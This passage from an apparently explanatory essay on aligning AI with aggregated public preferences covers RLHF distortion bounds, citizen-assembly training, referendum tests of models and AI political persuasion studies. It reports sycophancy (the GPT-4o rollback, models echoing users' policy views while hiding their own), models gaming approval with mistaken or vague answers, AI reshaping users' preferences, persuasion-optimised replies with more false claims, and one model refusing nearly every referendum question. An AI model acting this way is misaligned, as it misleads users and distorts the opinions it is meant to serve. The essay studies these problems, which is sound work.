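At $\beta = 5$ the bound is 2.5 × 1.0067 / 0.9933 ≈ 2.53, so in the worst case people get only about 40% of the satisfaction they could have had. The bound is about 1.3 at $\beta = 2$ and 5.0 at $\beta = 10$.

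The proof uses a population in which a minority badly wants one special answer and everyone else mildly prefers the others. For example, with $\beta = 5$, 20% of people value the special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while 80% value it at 0 and the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses the special answer, and the majority chooses against it only 62% of the time. These effects cancel out, so people split about 50–50 on every pair of answers, and the data doesn't show which answer is special. But the special answer's average utility is 0.20, which is 2.5 times the 0.08 average for each of the others. If there are many answers, a developer who has to guess will almost certainly pick one of the others.

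Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with a newer method called Nash learning from human feedback. This method looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons, rather than giving each answer a score. In the Borda example with error-free choices, it would always give A, since A beats every other answer. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A by equal margins, it would give each answer a third of the time.

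| Method | Worst-case distortion for large β | At β = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | about β/2 | 2.53 |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | 2.53 |
| RLHF | between about β and a multiple of β² | above 2.53, at most 6.42 |

So Nash learning has the best possible guarantee, but for some populations it does no better than RLHF. It chooses A even if the 40 people who dislike A have the most at stake.

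The figures for RLHF apply when there is no limit on how far training can change the model. Developers usually keep the model close to its original behaviour, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. In the example constructed to show this, most of the comparisons involve an answer that the model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but wrongly orders the other answers, which are the only ones the model can realistically give. Nash learning's guarantee still holds when the model is kept close to its original behaviour.

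This result is less damaging to RLHF than it first seemed. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traced the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the original model tends to give. Without that mismatch, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards has distortion of at most a constant multiple of $\beta$, which is the best possible apart from the constant. A developer can therefore avoid much of the loss by having people compare answers drawn from the model that is about to be trained, but the loss that no method can avoid remains.

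### Getting more than one comparison

Giving different groups of users different answers can satisfy their preferences better than giving everyone the same one. If half of the users value one answer at 1 and another at 0, and the other half value them the opposite way, any single mixture of the two answers yields an average of 0.5. Giving each half its favourite yields 1. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) designed a method that uses what a developer knows about users to tailor answers to different groups. It achieves the bound of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. In the worst-served group, the distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This approach suits coffee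 and private advice, but not decisions that apply to everyone, such as whether a town should close its main street.

Developers can also ask each person for more than one comparison. A single comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split evenly between people who feel strongly. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the kinds of people and how many there are of each. But Gölz and colleagues show that extra comparisons don't improve the guarantee of any method that almost never picks an answer that loses to every rival. To do better, a method must sometimes choose an answer most people voted against, as a utilitarian would in the town.

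The surveyor could ask residents how much they would gain or lose, but residents would have a reason to exaggerate. If the 40 opponents would lose only 1 each, the closure is worth 60 − 40 = 20. They could turn this into −20 and keep the street open by claiming to lose 2 each. Halpern and colleagues mention the time people take to choose as another source of information about how strongly they feel. Response time is harder to manipulate than a stated number, at least while people don't know anyone is measuring it.

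## What does a model do when it is fitted to majority opinion?

A head count keeps people from gaining influence by exaggerating their losses, because each "approve" counts as 1. No developer seems to have released a model that follows a pure majority-approval rule. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues came closest in *Utility Engineering* (2025), where they retrained a small language model to share the preferences of an imaginary assembly of American citizens.

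### Retraining a model to agree with an assembly

Mazeika and colleagues began by measuring what language models prefer. They described two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and the United States adopting a carbon tax, and asked the model which it would rather have. They asked each question many times and in both orders, because a model that is indifferent often just picks whichever option comes first. They then gave every outcome $x$ a mean utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, chosen so that

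$$P(x \text{ chosen over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $x$ leads by 1 and both variances are 1, the model picks $x$ about 76% of the time. This resembles the reward model in RLHF, except that the choices come from the AI and not from human raters. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92% of choices that had played no part in the fitting. On 150 proposals for US policy, the models had similar preferences to one another, in line with earlier reports that language models lean left.

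The retraining had five steps:

1. The researchers took 373 outcomes and formed 15,932 pairs.
2. For each pair they created ten citizens. Each had an age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status and state drawn from census data, and a party drawn from the balance of parties in that state. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, played all ten.
3. One citizen, picked at random, gave an opinion in one to three sentences. Then the researchers picked a speaker at random again. All ten citizens saw both remarks.
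4. Each citizen thought about the question and voted for one of the two outcomes.
5. The researchers trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 80% of the pairs to reproduce the votes, while keeping its internal workings close to the original so that it would not lose its other abilities.

If a share $p$ of the citizens chose option A, and the small model answers "A" with probability $q$, the training minimises

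$$-p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

which is smallest at $q = p$. When six of the ten citizens choose A, a perfectly trained model therefore says "A" 60% of the time, much like the procedure of picking one person at random and following their ranking. It becomes a majority rule only if the developer makes the model always give its most probable answer.

Mazeika and colleagues tested the small model against the assembly's majority on the remaining 20% of pairs. It agreed with the majority 41.7% of the time before training and 79.6% afterwards. Its policy positions also moved away from those of the other models, which the researchers describe as a reduction in political bias.

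Llama-3.3-70B played the citizens in this assembly, and no humans took part. It was one of the models with the typical political leanings, and it also played the politicians whom the researchers used as reference points to map the models' politics. The bias was therefore reduced only by the standards of one language model, and simulated respondents have done poorly in tests against real ones, as Pew found.

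The assembly also involved much less deliberation than a deliberative poll, since the citizens heard two short remarks and no experts. Ten people are too few to represent a divided public. If 60% of all possible citizens prefer A, a random ten will favour A 63% of the time, tie 20% of the time and favour B 17% of the time. Many of these errors would average out, because each outcome appeared in about 68 training pairs. But the test pairs came from the same 373 outcomes, so the test gives only weak evidence about how the model would handle a subject absent from the training data.

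In the version that Mazeika and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in December 2025, an assembly of six citizens voted on each pair without discussion, and each citizen was equally likely to be a Democrat or a Republican. The prompt told Democrats not to take far-left positions and Republicans not to take moderate ones. This time agreement rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

Before any training, the same small model agreed with the assembly in one version 42% of the time and with the assembly in the other 73%. Too much changed between the versions to say why. Anyone reading "aligned with a citizen assembly" would still want to know which assembly. *AI Safety Newsletter #48*, from the Center for AI Safety, which led the research, says that determining whose values to encode "remains a critical open problem".

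Models can also be trained on real people's answers. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss candidates, six German parties and 21 American survey respondents. Each model gave a reason and then an answer, and received a reward when the answer matched the real one. The models then answered questions left out of training. On a measure of accuracy that weights each possible answer equally, the best method scored 71 for the Swiss candidates, where guessing would score 50, and 45 for the Americans, where guessing would score 33.

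These are modest results for models that had seen 48 of a candidate's answers or 67 of a respondent's. The errors were also biased, making the copies of the Swiss candidates more centrist and more conservative than the candidates themselves. The surveys recorded only answers, so the models had to make up the reasons. One model learned to agree, as its respondent had, that unequal chances in life are not a big problem, and it explained that inequality encourages hard work, though the respondent may have had quite different reasons.

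### Election results as a target

Elections record real people's choices, and AI developers don't have to pay for them. Dan Hendrycks, the senior author of *Utility Engineering*, directs the Center for AI Safety and advises Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. In February 2025 he suggested to Will Knight of Wired that election results could set the default for models' political views. American models would then have leaned slightly towards Donald Trump, who had just won the popular vote.

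Using an election has several advantages. Voters have months to hear both sides, they vote in secret, and they have to live under the winner. Rival parties watch the count. A developer can't reword the question or leave out the people whose answers it dislikes. The next election can reverse the result, so the default would never be permanent. An election is also the work of a lasting public, the kind that shapes how people act together. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes research on AI and democracy for neglecting such publics and concentrating on randomly selected assemblies.

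But a vote for a candidate is not a vote for each of her positions. Suppose the town elects a mayor. Reed and Shaw disagree about three issues, and each resident votes for the candidate they agree with more often:

| Residents | Agree on the street with | Agree on parking fees with | Agree on the library with | Vote for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | Reed | Reed | Shaw | Reed |
| 20 | Reed | Shaw | Reed | Reed |
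| 20 | Shaw | Reed | Reed | Reed |
| 40 | Shaw | Shaw | Shaw | Shaw |

Reed beats Shaw by 60 votes to 40, although 60 of the 100 residents agree with Shaw about the street, 60 about the fees and 60 about the library. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. A model that adopted the winner's views would state the minority's position on all three issues. In real elections, voters also care about things like a candidate's honesty or the price of food, which makes it even harder to infer their positions on issues from the result.

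It is also unclear how far a model should lean. Trump won 49.8% of the vote in 2024 and Kamala Harris 48.3%. If models took each side in proportion to its votes, no user would notice the difference from an even split. If they always took the winner's side, their answers on many subjects would have depended on how fewer than one voter in a hundred voted. About a third of eligible Americans did not vote, and many people who use American models live in other countries. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley, asks which side an AI should then favour "in every election worldwide".

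### Do models already agree with majorities?

Referendums avoid Ostrogorski's paradox because people vote on one proposal at a time. Switzerland holds about ten national referendums a year and sends every voter an official booklet explaining them. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave these booklets to nine leading language models and asked them to vote yes or no on 48 proposals from 2021 to 2026. In the main test, which used short summaries in German, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time. The other eight models matched the voters' decision on between 60.4% (xAI's Grok 4.20) and 97.9% (OpenAI's GPT-5.4) of the proposals.

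Nobody had trained these models to match Swiss voters, so their agreement with those voters must have another cause. Grok answered yes only three times, and Mistral Large, a French model, eight times. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, and Barmettler concludes that they are averse to change rather than biased to the left or right.

Grok's 60% agreement with the voters is barely better than the 54% that answering no to every proposal would have produced. The 54% can be worked out from two models' results. GPT-5.4 answered yes to 23 of the 48 proposals and differed from the voters on one, while Grok answered yes to 3 and matched the voters on 29. Both results are possible only if the voters rejected 26 proposals.

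Models may also agree with the majority because they are centrist. Barmettler also gave 66 models a Swiss voter questionnaire with 75 general policy questions and found the usual lean to the left. On the referendums, however, most models agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right. If people support proposals close to their own views, the winning side will usually include the voters in the middle. A centrist model will then often agree with the majority, even if it has no information about what people want.

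Centrism doesn't fully explain the highest scores, though. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 agreed with the main centre party 88% of the time but with the voters only 70% of the time. Memory is a likelier explanation for GPT-5.4's score, since the results of most of these referendums were in the news before its training ended. Barmettler checked whether models did worse on referendums held after their release. Two older models did, by 5 and 12.5 percentage points, but each comparison used only eight later votes. The check is of little use for GPT-5.4, which came out around the time of the last referendum.

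The models were least reliable when the vote was close. In 13 of the referendums, the winning side got 55% or less. Two models still matched at least 12 of these results, but the other six each matched between 5 and 9. Coin tosses would match 6.5 on average.

### What the majority-approval rule rewards

A model trained on the majority-approval rule is rewarded when people approve of what it says. Let $A(s)$ be the share of people who approve of a statement $s$, and $U(s)$ the total satisfaction that would result from acting on it. The rule selects for $A$ alone, so it favours anything that raises $A$, even if $U$ stays the same or falls. Nobody has published a test of a model trained on this rule, so claims about the rule's faults rest partly on inference.

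Fitting a model to majority opinion rewards it for agreeing with common mistakes. In the town, 60 residents approve the statement "Close the street, and vans will still deliver", including 25 who are wrong about the vans. Only 35 approve "Close the street, although vans won't be able to deliver". A model that can choose its words will therefore repeat the mistake as well as the conclusion people drew from it. Nobody has observed this with a majority as the target, but something similar happens with individual raters. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that people sometimes preferred a well-written reply that endorsed a user's mistake over a correct one.

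Vague statements do well too. Suppose that besides "close it" and "keep it open" the model may say "The town should balance the needs of residents and drivers". Perhaps 85 of the 100 residents would approve, so this statement wins, but the council learns nothing from it. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes related evidence from Andrew Hall and colleagues at the Stanford Graduate School of Business. When they prompted models to be neutral, users found the answers less biased and rated their quality higher. A neutral answer can be informative, so these users weren't necessarily rewarding vagueness. But an evasion can get the same approval score as a fair summary of both sides, and it is easier to write.

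Sensitivity to wording is a bigger problem when a model chooses the wording. Suppose that, averaged across all possible wordings, 50% of residents approve of closing the street and 50% approve of keeping it open. Each wording moves the result up or down, typically by about 5 points. The best of five wordings will get about 56% on average, and the best of twenty about 59%. If a developer tests twenty wordings of "close it" and five of "keep it open", and keeps the best of each, closing will probably win. The effects of wording on human answers are well documented, as in the earlier experiments on forbidding speeches and admitting reporters. The claim that a model would exploit these effects is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because this kind of training searches for high-scoring outputs.

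Models' answers depend on how a question is asked, though some models are much more sensitive to this than others. In Barmettler's study, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 98% of the proposals, while Mistral Large did so on only 50%. Mistral answered yes to 17% of the proposals in German. In Romansh, it refused 42% of the questions and answered yes to 82% of the rest. So even a model with an agreed target may report different majority opinions in different languages.

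A head count also neglects minorities with a lot at stake, like the town's 40 opponents, and this gets worse over many decisions. If the same 60 people agree on ten questions, they win all ten, but if alliances shift between questions, nearly everyone wins sometimes. Mazeika and colleagues' training target would at least have kept the minority's view in 40% of the answers. The arithmetic makes it almost certain that a model fitted to a majority would have this cumulative effect on minorities, though nobody has measured it.

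Finally, people approve or disapprove of a statement before they see its results. "Close the street and keep every parking space" might win 75 approvals even if it is impossible. The resident who looks forward to café tables under her window approves now and will regret it in June. The survey is over by then, so the model's data doesn't include her regret. Evidence for this problem comes from products that learn from their users.

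### Telling each user what they already think

A model that answers "close it" to everyone in the town gets 60 approvals, while one that answers "close it" to the 60 supporters and "keep it open" to the 40 opponents gets 100. If a developer measures approval one conversation at a time, training will favour the second model. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user.

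On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised bad ideas and endorsed whatever they told it, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In May the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this seemed to have weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but users in a trial had liked the new version, and OpenAI decided to release it based on their response.

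This is good evidence that approval can rise while the quality of advice falls, but weaker evidence about the thumbs-up button in particular, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. The tendency also predates that update. Astral Codex Ten's *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?* discusses tests of early models in which larger size and more training made a model more likely to endorse almost any opinion, liberal or conservative.

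Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tested six newer models on 220 contested questions, 50 of them about public policy, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They wrote two opposing answers to each question and first made each model choose a side. Then, in a new conversation, a user said they leaned towards one answer and asked for help thinking the question through. Two other language models scored every reply from −4 to +4 by which side it supported and how strongly.

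Let $s_1$ be the score when the user leans towards the side the model chose, and $s_2$ the score when the user leans the other way, with positive numbers always meaning support for the model's own side. Then

$$m = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2} \qquad\qquad d = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{2}$$

$m$ measures how far the model pushes its own view, and $d$ measures how far it follows the user. A model that always backs the user scores +4 and −4, so $m = 0$ and $d = 4$. A model that always argues for its own side scores +4 both times, so $m = 4$ and $d = 0$.

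On public policy, three of the six models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B) adopted and amplified whatever position the user took. Grok 4.6 tended to argue for its own view. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. All six could argue either side at nearly full strength when a user asked them to, so the differences don't come from a lack of ability. Pradhan and colleagues attribute them to training, whether or not the developers intended them.

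A model can follow the user and still have a view of its own. Ministral's replies on policy almost perfectly followed the user, but by examining its internal activity, the researchers could tell which side it had chosen 88% of the time, compared with 53% for a simple baseline. Across all subjects and models, when models did argue against a user, they didn't mention having a position of their own in 85% of replies.

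Two AI judges made these measurements and agreed closely, but people might have scored some replies differently. Still, the variation between models is too large to come from judging errors alone. It suggests that learning from human feedback doesn't inevitably produce sycophancy, since the developers all use such feedback in some form and their models still differ widely.

Sycophancy is only indirect evidence about the majority-approval rule, because the rule gives everyone the same answer and so can't flatter each user in turn. Under the rule, 40 of the town's residents would hear that most people disagree with them. There would still be an incentive to say what people like to hear, but it would apply to the group as a whole. A developer who used the rule would also have to resist tailoring answers to each user, which could easily raise approvals from 60 to 100. Sarah Cen, who worked on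 an MIT study of 16 million chatbot answers about an election, recommends avoiding personalised answers to political questions. She told Fortune (2025) that it could be better to start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation develop from there.

### The case for following the public

Despite these faults, the majority-approval rule may be better than what happens now. Somebody has to decide how a model answers political questions, and at present its developer does, usually out of public view.

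Musk's company, xAI, has shown how easily a developer can intervene. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reported that in February 2025 Grok was blocking results that said Musk and Trump spread misinformation, and that xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. In July users noticed that Grok's answers had moved to the right. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2025) attributed this to a change in its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The New York Times then put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third, mostly on social issues, to the left. Musk's control was imperfect, but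 the attempt took only a few updates, and users had no say in it.

Other developers say that their models are neutral. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI published studies to that effect within a few weeks of each other. Each company tested its own models, and users may disagree with the results. In the research that Harrison describes, both Republicans and Democrats thought that popular models leaned left on contentious topics.

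A target based on public approval would have three advantages over one based on developers' private views. Outsiders could check it by comparing the model's answers with a published survey. The company's owner couldn't secretly change it by editing a prompt. And it would give a billionaire's opinion the same weight as anyone else's. The majority could still be wrong, but people who lose a fair count have less reason to complain than people who were never asked. Preference utilitarians should care about this too, because developers are few and unusual, and their private views are probably worse evidence than public approval of what satisfies everyone else.

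Stray adds a practical argument that developers can measure approval, whereas telling a model to be objective doesn't settle how it should answer, because a writer can mislead by choosing which true facts to include. He would ask people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their view, then choose the answer with the highest approval that both sides share equally, even if another answer has more approval overall. Suppose 60% of people support the closure. If 80% of supporters and 30% of opponents approve of one answer, and 55% of each group approve of another, the first has more approval overall, 60% to 55%, but Stray would choose the second.

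The claim that a developer can't easily bend public opinion is the weakest part of the defence, because the developer can still choose the population, the list of positions, the wording and the date of the survey. Between the two versions of *Utility Engineering*, the researchers changed how they assigned parties to the simulated citizens and told Republicans not to be moderate. They may have had good reasons, such as correcting for the leanings of the model that played the citizens, and they published the details. But a less scrupulous developer could use the same kinds of choices to get the majority it wanted.

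A developer could limit its own discretion by committing in advance to votes in which somebody else writes the questions and counts the answers, such as Swiss referendums. But there were only 48 in the five years that Barmettler studied, and users ask about far more topics than those referendums covered. The developer would still have to choose the questions for the rest.

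## Can an AI count preferences that it has helped to form?

Surveys, referendums and elections record what people want on the day, regardless of why they want it, and the utilitarian formula does the same. But sometimes people's preferences are caused by the very situation that those preferences are supposed to help us judge.

### Sour grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster took up this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour anyway. A utilitarian who interviewed him would conclude that he loses nothing by going without them. The fox has an adaptive preference, one that has shrunk or shifted to fit his options. Elster contrasted the fox, whose desire changed without his choosing or noticing it, with a Stoic or a Buddhist, who deliberately trains himself to want less.

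Amartya Sen found a real case in a health survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In an area near Calcutta, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, a notably deprived group. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. Men there moved on to better-paid work and women never did, but Jayamma seemed to regard this as the way things were.

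More information doesn't necessarily help. The fox in the fable has a false belief about the grapes, which tasting them would correct, but a fox who had lost his appetite for grapes would have no false belief to correct. Suppose Ruth, who lives in the town, used to love walking to the market on the main street, but twenty years of heavy traffic have left her with no wish to go. She can learn every fact about the proposed closure and still not care. Her informed preference would then be the same as her actual one, and the sum would include no gain for her. The longer the traffic has kept people away, the less they seem to gain from its removal.

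One remedy is to discount preferences like Ruth's, but that can insult the people who hold them. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes points out that when disabled people say their lives go well, others who know less about such lives often dismiss this as adaptation. Uma Narayan objects to treating women in traditional communities as dupes when many of them see a custom's drawbacks clearly and bargain within it. Adapting is also often sensible, as when a man who will never play professional football discovers that he likes coaching.

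The objection is stronger in some cases than in others. A doctor could have examined the widows to find out whether they were ill, but no examination can show whether Ruth ought to want her walks back. Nussbaum would judge a life like Jayamma's by what a person is able to do and be, a standard that doesn't depend on what she prefers. A preference utilitarian has no such standard and can only ask Ruth more questions.

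### Two ways to win approval

An AI system trained for approval can raise its score by changing people's minds, whereas traffic gains nothing from Ruth's indifference. Let $A(p, m)$ be the share of people who approve of position $p$ after hearing messages $m$ from the model. Training that rewards $A$ can raise it by changing $p$ or $m$. In the town, a model that answers "keep it open" starts with 40 approvals. It would get 60 by switching to "close it", or 65 by keeping its answer and winning over 25 residents.

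The majority-approval rule takes its numbers from a survey, so a model can't gain by persuading people during a conversation, but what it tells residents between surveys can change the next result. Suppose it tells everyone that most people want the street closed, and each year a tenth of the remaining opponents change their minds because of this. After five years the majority has grown from 60 to about 76 percent. A developer might take that as stronger evidence for closing the street, though nobody has learned anything about traffic.

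Forbidding all influence wouldn't work either. Stray points out that a developer could train a model to leave users' voting intentions unchanged, but such a model would have to stop people from changing their minds. It might hide important facts or argue against a user who was starting to have doubts, so the 25 residents who were wrong about the vans would keep their mistaken belief.

### Which Bob should the system satisfy?

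*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the usual assumption that a person has one fixed set of preferences. In its model, a person's state of mind determines how they score the AI's actions, and those actions can change that state of mind.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob as he is now scores each day without them at 10 and each day with them at −100. One day of conspiracy theories turns him into a believer, who scores a day with them at 100 and a day without them at −100. Over three days, the totals depend on which preferences the developer counts:

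| Preferences that count | Never show them | Always show them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob's original ones | 30 | −300 |
| Those he has on each day | 30 | 100 |
| Those he ends up with | 30 | 300 |

The system should leave Bob alone according to his original preferences, but convert him according to either of the other standards. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF is closest to the last row, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer that persuades the rater gets a high score, whether it uses evidence or flattery.

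Carroll and colleagues give a second story with exactly the same numbers, which is a reason not to settle on the first row. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants them even for the times when she is tired. Many people who would side with the earlier Bob would side with the later Diana, and a rule based only on the numbers can't agree with them in both cases.

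Another drawback of counting original preferences is that if Bob starts out as a believer, the system will keep him one, and will pull him back if he loses interest. The rule also doesn't reliably stop a system from changing people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and then keeps him there.

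Making the system short-sighted helps in Bob's case, because over two days converting him scores −100 + 100 = 0 on the second standard, while leaving him alone scores 20. But a short-sighted system would choose clickbait, because its benefits come immediately and its harms come later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either invites unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. One uses the preferences people would have had without the AI. That would protect Bob, but Ruth and Jayamma formed their preferences without any AI, and that doesn't make those preferences more trustworthy. The most cautious objective lets the system act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to what happens if the system does nothing, which means it never acts in Bob's or Diana's case.

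### How far do models move people?

All this matters in practice only if AI systems can change what people want. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence from 935 registered American voters. In the study, 695 of them discussed Joe Biden and Donald Trump with one of three models for five exchanges, and the other 240 wrote down their own thoughts on political questions. Nobody had told the models to persuade anyone, but all three favoured Biden. Among those who talked to a model, average support for him rose from 50.8% to 52.4%, and his lead rose from 0.7 to 4.6 points. The lead grew more because someone who moved from 50% to 51% counted as a whole new vote. Compared with the people who only wrote, the effect was between 1.5 and 2.3 points, depending on the model.

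In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025) report a similar result for policy issues. Voters who discussed an issue with a model moved an average of 3.5 points towards the model's position.

Models that try to persuade have larger effects. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a leading candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The chatbots changed people's preferences between candidates more than video advertisements usually do, although participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

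*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with 76,977 responses from adults in the United Kingdom. Nineteen models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues. A conversation typically moved people about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence helped more than tailoring arguments to the individual, which added less than a point.

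One part of the study comes close to training a model to change minds. The researchers fitted a reward model to earlier conversations to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most. At each turn the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. For two open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points. It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, though the researchers had not asked for false claims. They estimated that combining every technique would have an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation. The errors seem to be a by-product of making more claims, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive.

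AI can change revealed preferences as well as stated ones, so a developer can't avoid the problem just by watching what people do instead of asking what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 14,779 British adults. After talking with an AI for about seven minutes, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in the first study and 19.7 points more likely in the second. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. A rise in signatures may therefore mean that a model got existing supporters to act without giving anyone a new preference.

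Models also compare well with human persuaders. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that chatbots raised support on immigration by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. This comparison isn't quite fair, because a video can't answer objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes a fairer one, in which the human side included four world champion debaters.

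In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested more ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After a month, some participants got a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group had a single open conversation about basic income at the end, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

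Part of the reason is that the chatbot seldom made the hidden arguments. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

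If a model pushed everyone in the town against the closure, a shift of 1 point would leave 59 to 41 in favour, while a shift of 21 points would reverse the majority, to 39 to 61. The study by Velez and colleagues is good evidence that a company would struggle to achieve the second result in secret. It is less reassuring about a model that openly states positions when users ask for them, since those users have started a political conversation. Such a model wouldn't be trying to persuade, so the 2 points that Potter and colleagues found are probably a better guide than 21. A 2-point shift is enough to change the result on close issues, and a model that gave everyone the same answer would push them all in the same direction.

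### Comparing AI influence with deliberation

Some of this influence is surely good. A model that told the 25 residents about the ban on vans would change their minds, and most preference utilitarians would approve. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to tell good influence from bad without deciding which opinions are right. It compares how people's views change after they talk to an AI with how views changed in deliberative polls.

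They took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, which had 2,460 participants in total. Of these, 29 concerned taxes, benefits, energy and voting, and 36 how chatbots should behave. They then recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each one a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, as they might with a curious friend. The rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

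About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. The average person's ratings moved by 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals, although some of that is because survey answers ordinarily vary. The six models had very similar effects.

For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after AI conversations with the average change in the original poll. The two were positively associated for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). They detected no association among people who talked about travel (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

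A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no association. It doesn't measure how strong the association is, but the strength can be roughly estimated from the p-value and the number of proposals. If the p-values came from an ordinary two-sided test that treated the proposals as independent, the correlations would be about 0.43 across 29 proposals and 0.42 across 36. Proposals on the same topic are related, so a test that allowed for this would probably need a higher correlation to give the same p-values. If the correlation is 0.42 and changes are up as often as down, the AI and the poll would move opinion the same way on about 64% of proposals, compared with 50% by chance. Hewitt and colleagues add that random error in both sets of results makes the measured association weaker than the true one.

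Unlike deliberation, the AI conversations didn't bring people's ratings closer together. Deliberation had reduced the standard deviation of the ratings by 0.13. After AI conversations it rose by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on the others, though the difference from the control group could be due to chance. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suspect sycophancy, since a chatbot that agrees with each user won't bring opponents together, but they didn't test this.

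### Is the same direction good enough?

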